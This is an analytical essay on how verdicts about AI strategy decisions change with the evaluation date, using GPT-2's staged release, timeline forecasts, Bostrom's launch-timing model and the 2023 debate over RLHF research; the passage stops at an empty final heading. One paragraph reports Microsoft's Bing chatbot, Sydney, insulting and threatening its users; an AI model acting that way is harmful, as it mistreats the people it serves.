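# Time horizons and delayed reversals in judging AI strategy decisions

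## Why a verdict depends on when it is made

Whether a decision about AI seems to have done good or harm can depend on when it is judged. A laboratory that withholds a model, a company that starts a safety team or a government that restricts chip sales causes some effects within weeks and others only after years. The early effects may be bad and the later ones good, or the reverse. OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is a small case, but people have kept judging it for seven years and have reached different verdicts.

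### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening sentence or two, the model could continue for several paragraphs, and after a few tries the result often came close to human writing. It was a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability reached at the time. *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Alongside it, OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing.

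OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped the delay would keep the number of such groups small at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions, with time to study each before the next. In August, MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the May version roughly a quarter. A version half the full size came out that month, and the complete model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). OpenAI had withheld the full model for a little under nine months.

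Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model from the day it was announced. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely but not exclusively negative. The critics thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of withholding it for the press coverage. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, asking for the full model. It then published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which questioned the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

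At six months OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that other developers, including the makers of a similar model called GROVER, had adopted staged release. At nine months it reported no strong evidence of misuse, but added that it could not know of every threat. Because the public had only the smaller versions during those nine months, this finding is poor evidence about whether people would have misused the full model had it been released in February.

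Better evidence came later, once anyone could run the full model. Five years on, Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, concluded in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less effect than OpenAI had expected. Clark also suspected that the delay had backfired, because other developers built and released systems comparable to GPT-2 partly to prove OpenAI wrong. One of his examples is GROVER, which OpenAI had cited in 2019 as a sign that its caution was spreading. The same event was therefore counted as a benefit in 2019 and as a drawback in 2024. Which judgment is right depends on what GROVER's makers would have done if OpenAI had released everything at once, and neither account shows what they would have done.

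In March 2025 OpenAI gave a new account of its GPT-2 decision. *How we think about safety and alignment* ties the decision to an older theory that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any task a person can) would arrive in a single jump. Under that theory, a laboratory can only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI now expected gradual progress and preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and learning from how people use it before releasing the next.

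Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called OpenAI's new account of that release a rewriting of history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that none of the caution was based on a theory of sudden AGI. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which made GPT-2 an early example of iterative deployment. He also thought the new account set a burden of proof under which a developer keeps shipping unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

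In TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage asked what evidence there was that the caution had been disproportionate *ex ante*, that is, given what OpenAI knew at the time. He granted that *ex post*, with the outcome known, an immediate release "prob. would have been OK". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted OpenAI's passage with the word "disproportionate", where OpenAI's page now has "outsized". The difference matters because disproportionate caution is a mistake by definition, while outsized caution may only be large. Mowshowitz agreed with Brundage, arguing that the worries look silly now, but the reason to release in steps is to find out whether they are silly while one can still stop.

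### Three reasons a verdict changes

An *intervention* is a deliberate decision meant to change how AI develops or how people govern it. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. An intervention's *sign* is whether its net effect, compared with the counterfactual, is good or bad by some stated measure. The *evaluation date* is the date up to which a judge counts effects, which may differ from the date the judge is writing. For example, someone in 2026 can ask what the staged release had achieved by November 2019.

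Sometimes a verdict changes because the overall effect has gone from harmful to helpful, or the reverse. Suppose the staged release denied researchers access for nine months and had brought no benefit by the end of 2019, but also led laboratories to adopt a habit that prevented a serious cyberattack in 2026. A judge would be right to call the release harmful when counting effects up to 2019, and right to call it helpful when counting them up to 2026.

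A verdict can also change because people learn more about an effect, even if the effect itself stays the same. In February 2019, nobody could tell whether releasing the full GPT-2 would set off a wave of spam that spring. By 2024, Clark had much more evidence. That evidence didn't change what the delay had done, but it bears on the verdict for every evaluation date, including the earliest.

A verdict can also change because the judge's standards change. Two people may agree about every effect of a decision and still disagree about the decision, because one judges it by how it turned out and the other by whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time. They may also differ over how much proof of danger they want before accepting a delay.

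The GPT-2 dispute of 2025 is mainly about standards. OpenAI and Brundage nearly agree about the outcome, since Brundage conceded that an immediate release would probably have done no great harm. Better evidence made that concession possible. They disagree about whether a harmless outcome counts against people who had to decide without knowing it, and about how much proof a laboratory should require next time.

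OpenAI's change of theory complicates this a little. Whether AGI will come suddenly is a question about the world, and one could file a new answer to it under evidence. It is not evidence about what a nine-month delay did in 2019, though. It bears on how cautious to be with weak systems in general, so in this argument it does the work of a new standard. There is also a plain historical disagreement about why OpenAI withheld the model, and here Brundage seems to have the better case. The 2019 announcement is about human misuse and publication norms, with no mention of a sudden jump, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected such concerns to grow over time. (A public announcement is of course not a full record of anyone's motives.)

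Nobody in that exchange argued that the effect of the staged release had reversed. A case for a reversal appeared only in April 2026, when Anthropic, which Clark and other former OpenAI staff had founded, limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls it the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed general release for fear of disrupting society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also worked on GPT-2, later put the delay at four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* treats GPT-2 as a precedent that the industry abandoned and later revived. It also cites the engineer Chip Huyen, who said in 2019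 that staging did little for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent.

If the GPT-2 episode made Anthropic more willing to hold Mythos back, and if holding it back prevented attacks, then GPT-2's staged release had a benefit that appeared seven years later. Both conditions are uncertain. The overlap in people makes some influence plausible, but Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and a company in that position might well have waited without any precedent. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, also connects the 2019 and 2026 decisions, but sees only a publicity routine in both.

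### The two basic shapes

A *delayed sign reversal* occurs when the running total of an intervention's good and bad effects changes sign as the evaluation date moves later. The *crossover date* is when the total passes through zero.

In one basic pattern, a decision's costs come before its benefits. A household spends $3,000 on insulating its roof and then saves $600 a year on heating. After *T* years the total is −3,000 + 600*T* dollars, which is −$1,800 after two years and +$600 after six. The total reaches zero at the end of year five, which is the crossover date. But the yearly effect is positive from the first winter, so a judge who looks only at the latest year will approve of the insulation long before the household has its money back.

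In the other shape, the benefit comes first and the loss later. A driver skips the car's servicing and saves $300 a year, until the engine fails in the fourth year and the repair costs $2,500. After two years the driver is $600 ahead. After the repair, even counting three years of savings, the driver is $1,600 behind. The total rises steadily and then drops, without a gradual decline that anyone could watch, so someone checking the accounts at year two would find nothing wrong with them.

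The net effect of a real intervention can cross zero more than once, or never. The cost-first shape also lets anyone defending a failure claim that the benefits are still coming. Some benefits may come too late to count. The *end date* is the date after which further effects no longer matter to the verdict. For the household, it might be the day the city demolishes the house. If that happens in year three, the household has lost $1,200 on the insulation, and the crossover at year five is irrelevant. For decisions about AI, the usual candidate is the arrival of AI that makes the outcome irreversible, whether good or bad.

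Two further quantities make the effects of AI decisions harder to add up than heating bills. One is *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, so the effects of withholding something wear off. Clark cites a public estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019, and estimates that it cost about $250 by 2024. Any protection OpenAI gained by withholding the weights would have shrunk at roughly that pace even if it had never released them. Slowing down may also leave compute unused and so make a later jump faster, a worry known as compute overhang.

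The other is *hazard*, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A steady hazard of 0.1% a month comes to about 1.2% over a year and about 11% over ten years. An intervention may lower the hazard in its first years and raise it afterwards, or the reverse, and a raised hazard may have no visible effect for a long time. Two years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the hazard is 0.1% a month rather than 0.5%, because the chance of two such years is about 98% at the lower hazard and still about 89% at the higher one.

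### Why two or three years

People tend to judge AI decisions after two or three years, probably because many grants, budget plans and jobs last about that long and newer models have replaced the one in dispute by then. Funders, managers and journalists therefore all have reason to ask how things went. These reasons are unrelated to how long an intervention takes to produce its effects.

For GPT-2, the window would have run from February 2021 to February 2022. ChatGPT, one of the simple interfaces that Clark blames for misuse at scale, came out in November 2022, and Anthropic's decision about Mythos was more than four years away. A judge in that window would have seen a harmless model and a release practice that the industry had dropped, and would reasonably have called the episode a fuss about nothing. Judging later has problems too. By 2026, so many other things had shaped how laboratories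 release models that GPT-2's influence is very hard to isolate. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was predictable all along, also makes it harder to judge OpenAI fairly on what it knew in February 2019.

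## Choosing the outcome, the comparison and the end date

People reached different verdicts on GPT-2 partly because they never agreed on what to measure or when to stop measuring. Anyone judging a decision about AI has to choose an outcome, decide whether to measure its current rate or its running total, decide how to line up the actual and alternative paths in time, and set an end date. Any of these choices can change whether the decision appears to have helped or hurt, even with the same facts, so it is best to make them before seeing the results.

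### The outcome

GPT-2's staged release looks harmful if we judge it by how many researchers could study a large language model in 2019, but it may look harmless or mildly good if we judge it by how much machine-written spam people received. To reach a single verdict, we have to put both outcomes in the same unit, which means deciding how large a reduction in spam would justify a month of lost research access.

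The choice matters more when everyone's life is at stake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than any human, and counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine could then hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching now would kill everyone with probability *x*, it gives more expected years of life than never launching as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* is below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

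Suppose a one-year pause cuts the risk from 20% to 19%. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die of other causes during a year of waiting, so the pause lowers the average living person's life expectancy by about 13 years. It also raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 81%. The pause is therefore bad for the life expectancy of people alive today but good for humanity's survival, if nothing else threatens that survival during the year. Future generations have an interest only in humanity's survival. Bostrom leaves them for later work, though he cites his 2003 result that even very long delays can be best for them if the delay lowers the risk of extinction.

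### Rate and total

Suppose an AI company starts a safety team that costs 10 units a year. The team achieves little at first, but its benefits grow steadily, at a rate of 4*t* units a year once it has existed for *t* years. The yearly balance is then 4*t* − 10. The cumulative effect, V(*T*), is the sum of benefits minus costs from the start up to year *T*:

V(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ (4*t* − 10) d*t* = 2*T*² − 10*T*

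| Year *T* | Yearly balance at that moment | Cumulative effect V(*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −12 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 3 | +2 | −12 |
| 4 | +6 | −8 |
| 5 | +10 | 0 |
| 6 | +14 | +12 |
| 8 | +22 | +48 |

The yearly balance turns positive after 2.5 years, but the total doesn't do so until year 5. Although the team moves from net losses to net gains between years 2 and 3, the total is −12 at both points, so someone who compares only the totals might conclude that nothing is happening.

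People often confuse rates with totals. At year 3 the team's manager can correctly say that it now brings in more than it costs, but this doesn't show that the team has paid for itself. It is still 12 units down, which a critic might cite as a reason to close it, but closing it wouldn't recover those units, and another year would add 4. The total matters for judging whether the company was right to start the team, but the decision to keep it depends only on future balances.

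### Calendar time and capability level

Judging a delay requires comparing a path with the delay to one without it. Comparing them on the same date favours the delay almost automatically, because the delayed path has weaker models on that date.

Suppose a government pauses AI development for a year, so that a more dangerous generation of models arrives after 24 months instead of 12. The monthly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% with the existing models and 0.5% with the new ones, and nobody uses the pause to make either safer. By month 24, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is about 7.0% without the pause and 2.4% with it. The pause appears very effective at that date because the new models would have been in use for a year without it and are only just arriving with it. A comparison at month 24 would therefore favor a delay even if nobody used the time to reduce the risk.

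The alternative is to compare the paths at the same level of capability. If each path includes 12 months with the new models, the comparison ends at month 24 without the pause and month 36 with it. The chance of catastrophe is still 7.0% without the pause, but is now 8.1% with it. The pause looks slightly harmful because it added a year of risk from the old models without making the new ones safer. To break even, people would have had to use the extra year to cut the new models' hazard from 0.5% to 0.4% a month. That required reduction is more useful to know when judging a delay, and the calendar comparison doesn't show it.

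Comparing paths at equal capability doesn't suit every outcome. Deaths from disease and the work of parliaments and chip factories depend on calendar time. It can also be hard to tell when two models are equally capable, particularly if one came later and is cheaper to run. A sensible judge would match the paths by capability when assessing how dangerous the models are and how ready people are for them, and then count the harms and benefits of the extra months separately.

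METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases its new forecasts mainly on this estimate. If the estimate is right, a two-year evaluation starting now will cover about as much capability gain as a four-year one used to. A month of delay may also be more useful at some capability levels than at others. In Bostrom's model of pauses, for example, safety work goes fastest just after the system it concerns is built.

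### The end date

The safety team's total becomes positive only if we count past year 5. Suppose AI powerful enough to settle the outcome permanently arrives at year 4. V is then −8 and stays there, even though the team's yearly balance was rising, because the reversal was still a year away.

A real safety team exists for the arrival of such AI, so its effect on that event may well outweigh all its earlier effects. The judge still needs the end date, because this effect enters V as a single amount on that date, and its size depends on how far the team has got by then.

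Nobody knows the date, so the judge has to average over the possibilities. If the end is equally likely to come at year 3 or year 8, V is either −12 or +48, and its expected value is +18. On these numbers, the team is worth starting despite a 50% chance of a loss. The expected value would be negative only if the chance of the early date exceeded 80%.

Using the average date instead would understate this team's expected value. The average of 3 and 8 is 5.5, and V(5.5) is only +5.5. Because the team's benefits keep growing, a late end date raises the expected value more than an early one lowers it. For a team whose benefits level off, uncertainty about the date could reduce the expected value. The judge therefore needs the spread of possible dates for the arrival of powerful AI, as well as a single best guess.

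Forecasts of AI timelines can affect verdicts on past decisions. A judge who asks only what a team had achieved by December 2026 can ignore them. But if the company founded the team in January 2024, the team's total is now about −12 and will reach zero at the end of 2028. Whether founding it was a good decision, counting all its effects, therefore depends on the next few years.

Informed people disagree about this by decades. Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project together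 with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030, range March 2028 to October 2036 |
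| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast is for when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Kokotajlo and Erdil, by contrast, disagree about what will happen, mainly whether AI can keep speeding up AI research on a roughly fixed stock of compute, so that years of progress fit into months.

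Other prominent people's forecasts are closer to Kokotajlo's. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*).

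Recent results give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

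That panel's median of 2050 therefore looks too late. But people can be wrong about 18 months of progress without being wrong by decades about AGI, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found none especially reliable. Giving weight to both ends of the table seems better than relying on one forecast.

If the end date is the arrival of AI beyond any human expert, Kokotajlo should expect it to come before the team founded in 2024 breaks even, and Erdil should expect it to come afterwards. They could therefore expect opposite final verdicts on the team even if they agreed about everything it has done so far.

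Forecasts also move, in both directions. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved the expected date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the forecasters in the *Q3.5* update thought that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. A judge who set the end date at the end of 2030 in January and at the end of 2027 in November would have changed the verdict on the team from +28 to −8 within a year.

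The verdict changed because the judge has new evidence about the end date for counting effects. None of the team's effects changed, so this is not a delayed sign reversal.

The forecasts from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. That assumption works for judging a small safety team, which hardly affects the end date. A long pause would move the end date, so judging one requires two forecasts, one with the pause and one without it.

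A judge should choose the end date before seeing the data. With the safety team, a critic could stop at year 3 and a supporter at year 6, and both would be quoting correct figures. Real results are noisier, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a programme has no real effect and gains or loses one unit at random each year. Over ten years, there is about a 75% chance that its total is above zero at the end of at least one year, and the same chance that it is below zero at the end of at least one. Both happen about half the time, and then supporters and critics can each find a year that suits them.

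### Discounting

Discounting is more gradual than an end date because it gives effects less weight the later they arrive. For the safety team it makes little difference. A discount rate of 3% a year moves the crossover date from year 5 to about 5.1, and a rate of 10% moves it to about 5.5. Over a few years, the end date matters far more than the discount rate.

A judge who has already allowed for the chance that powerful AI arrives at year 3 should not also raise the discount rate for it, because that would count the same chance twice. Bostrom similarly uses the discount rate only for pure time preference, which means caring less about later years simply because they are later, and accounts separately for the risk of dying before then.

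Over longer periods discounting matters much more, and it can push in either direction. In Bostrom's basic timing model people face a yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40 until they launch superintelligence, and a rate *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Safety work lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by a constant fraction each year. These assumptions imply that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

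*P* = [*m*₀ + *r* − (*m*₁ + *r*)/*q*] / (*k* + *m*₀ + *r*)

Here *r* is the discount rate, *q* is how many times better a year of life is after the launch than before it, and *k* is the speed of safety progress (about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10% a year). If the risk is already below *P*, they should launch at once. Starting from a risk of 20%, the results are:

| Discount rate | Life after launch | Launch when the risk is | Best wait |
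|---|---|---|---|
| None | As good as now | 18.6% | 8.1 months |
| 3% | As good as now | 15.1% | 2.6 years |
| None | Twice as good | 18.9% | About 6 months |
| 3% | Twice as good | 24.7% or less | None |

The six-month wait comes from solving the formula, and the other three match the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When life after a successful launch is longer but no better, discounting favours a later launch, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries while the decades that people would lose in a failed launch keep most of their value. When life afterwards is much better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because waiting also means that people spend the years they care about most in the worse condition. With safety progress of 10% a year, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch when later life is about 23% better than life now.

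A judge can't assume that caring less about the future means caring less about speed. Two people could discount the future at 3%, agree about the risks and about how fast safety work is going, and still disagree about whether a two-year delay was a mistake. This could happen if one expects superintelligence to make life much better and the other expects it only to make life longer.

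## Tracing each effect and its delay in research on human feedback

After choosing an outcome and an end date, an evaluator still has to find the decision's effects. Most decisions about AI have several, which start at different times and push the outcome in different directions. Research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, is a good case to practise on. The researchers who developed RLHF wanted to make AI safer, but it also helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, which drew a lot of money into AI. Two well-informed people argued publicly in early 2023 about how these effects balanced out, and there are now almost four more years of evidence.

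### Listing the paths

A path is a chain of events that leads from the decision to the outcome. To find the paths, a judge can ask who acted differently because of the decision, then who acted differently because of them, and so on until the chain reaches the outcome. For each path, the judge should write down whether its effect is positive or negative, when the effect starts, how long it lasts and how quickly it fades.

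Fading is easy to forget. If a researcher publishes a method that others would have found two years later, the publication matters most at first and less and less as that later date approaches. Suppose a decision does harm at a rate of 20 units a year, and the rate halves every year. The total harm by year *T* is

(20 / ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻ᵀ)

which is 21.6 units after two years and never exceeds 28.9. Suppose the same decision also brings a benefit of 10 units a year, which starts after five years and doesn't fade. The net total is then −21.6 after two years and −18.4 after six, and it crosses zero shortly before the end of year eight. A judge who left the benefit off the list would put the final total at about −29, however long they waited.

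Each link in a path should leave a dated trace. If a paper changed how a company trains its models, there may be a citation, a researcher who moved from one team to the other, or a published description of the company's method. The trace has to be later than the paper, and the link fails if the company was already training its models that way before the paper appeared. Writing down in advance when a trace should appear makes its absence easier to interpret. If a path should take six years, finding no trace after two years is almost no evidence against it, but finding none after ten is quite strong evidence.

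In his 2004 book *Politics in Time*, the political scientist Paul Pierson sorted causal paths by whether the cause and the outcome each unfold quickly or slowly, and illustrated the four combinations with natural events. A tornado forms quickly and does its damage quickly. A meteorite strikes in an instant, but the extinctions that follow take much longer. Pressure builds for decades before an earthquake, and then the ground gives way in seconds. In global warming, greenhouse gases build up slowly and temperatures rise slowly.

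Pierson complained that social scientists mostly look for events like tornadoes, whose causes and effects both unfold quickly. Analysts of AI understandably do the same, because they can count a product's users within weeks, but nobody publishes a monthly figure for how well people understand the systems they are building. Their accounts then cover only the quick effects. Analysts can partly correct this by giving each slow effect its own line before collecting any evidence and writing "unknown" there, because people tend to treat a blank line as zero.

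### How RLHF works and where it came from

The standard form of training with human feedback is the one OpenAI used in March 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) breaks it into three steps.

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
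2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and people choose the ones they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. The original model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the usual form of the reward model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

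P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for straying too far from the supervised fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd answers that score well but that people would dislike.

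The method is attractive because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. The reward model also extends their judgments to far more answers than they could read.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, first wrote about the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and has since given a fairly detailed history of it. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered testing the method with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The project worked better than they expected, and they published it that year. An early trial on a language model, also in 2017, didn't look promising enough to pursue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team on language models, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages. Irving then left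 for DeepMind. Christiano took over and polished the method until it seemed ready for products, and a group under Ryan Lowe turned it into InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, more than five years after the first paper.

### The argument of January 2023

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defence of research on human feedback. He expected that the simplest workable way to align AI, or make it do what people intend, would involve people judging a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI. He also expected the simple version to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of what a very capable system does. But he thought researchers would struggle to study that failure, or persuade others to study it, until somebody had built the simple version. More ambitious proposals, such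 as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts.

The main charge against Christiano was that RLHF made AI more useful and so brought dangerous AI closer. He replied that in early 2023 RLHF didn't matter much commercially. He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He also thought that holding it back would only lead to a faster jump later. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the hundred people who had sped up AI most, though not among the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called these guesses wild.

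Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, which Habryka compared to adding about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He also denied that others would have done the same work soon, saying that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF process was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

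Christiano at first found $10 billion unreasonable because so many things had contributed to AI investment that shares that large would add up to far more than there was to explain. He later noticed a flaw in this argument, which is that independent influences add up by their squares. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each move it by $10 billion up or down, because the square root of 100 × 10² is 100.

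Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally, which put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion dollars was only 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept that figure. He estimated that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than the average dollar of AI investment. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

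### Where they disagree

The figures in weeks are for the release of ChatGPT, while the few days in Christiano's footnote are for research he did years earlier. To estimate the research's effect from the release's, we need to know how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how soon someone else would have developed it. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half, which gives 4 to 8 weeks before allowing for others catching up. Christiano gave no percentage, but if we assume 20% for him, his range is one and a half to five and a half days. Their estimates of the money were quite close, but they could still differ about tenfold on the research.

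Christiano thinks ChatGPT was a shock because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would probably have noticed when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by fifteen weeks at most, and powerful AI by less, since much AI research was going ahead regardless. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would then be too high. This argument is weakest in assuming that GPT-4 would have had the same reception without ChatGPT. OpenAI might have sold it only to software developers, as it had GPT-3, and the public might have taken much longer to notice.

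It is harder to tell how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. The cleanest comparison was between two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the older one by supervised fine-tuning, partly on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and the newer one with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which the newer model was only modestly better. The models may have differed in other ways, and because the older one had also learned from human ratings, the comparison understates what human feedback contributed. The newer model came out only days before ChatGPT, so we can't tell how popular it would have been without a free chat window.

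Then in February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began insulting and threatening its users. Habryka saw Sydney as an example of a chatbot without RLHF and thought it would have failed as a product. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess. Another participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Both views may be partly right. RLHF could improve the average answer only a little but help a lot in avoiding the worst ones, which matter a great deal to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

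Later work gives Christiano some support. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, build on their Google DeepMind team's finding that supervised fine-tuning causes many of the Gemini model's safety-related behaviours. But they also found that a model picks up some behaviours from the "teacher" model that wrote its training examples, even after researchers filter out the examples that show them. The teacher has to learn good behaviour first, and they name reinforcement learning as one way to teach it. Imitation may work nearly as well partly because reinforcement learning has already shaped the model being imitated.

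When Habryka considered whether others would have done this work, he overlooked DeepMind, which published Sparrow, a dialogue system trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Sparrow isn't the independent example he had asked for, because Irving, one of its senior authors, belonged to Christiano's circle. Christiano's best candidate was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have turned to language models in any case. That seems likely, but it's unclear whether he would have done so in 2022 or a year or two later, and the size of the effect depends on the length of the delay.

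### The same research at three dates

We can compare the good and bad effects by measuring both in weeks of alignment research. Suppose RLHF research made dangerous AI arrive *W* weeks sooner and moved other alignment work ahead by *A* weeks. When AI reaches a given level of capability, researchers will then have done *A* − *W* more weeks of alignment work than they would have otherwise. This assumes that alignment work goes at a steady pace, which is doubtful. Under that assumption, defenders of RLHF have to show that it put other alignment work at least one or two months ahead on Habryka's figures, or a week ahead on Christiano's.

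At the end of 2019, *W* was close to zero, though probably slightly positive. No company was selling a product that used RLHF, and few people outside the field had heard of it. OpenAI had a working version for language models and a team that knew how to run it, but most of the value lay in what the team hoped to do next.

The harm had appeared by early 2023, but Christiano admitted that much of the hoped-for benefit had not. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size. The objection he found most convincing was that the follow-up work didn't get far until after GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that suited small models. That makes *A* much smaller than a head start of several years would suggest.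 A judge who accepted Habryka's figures in early 2023 would reasonably have called the research harmful, while one who accepted Christiano's could have called it mildly helpful.

ChatGPT also drew the attention of the public and governments to AI, and it was unclear whether that was good. Christiano thought getting their attention earlier might well be a benefit. Habryka worried that it would bring in more companies and make regulation harder, since Google and Microsoft would now have much more to lose.

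#### Capability by late 2026

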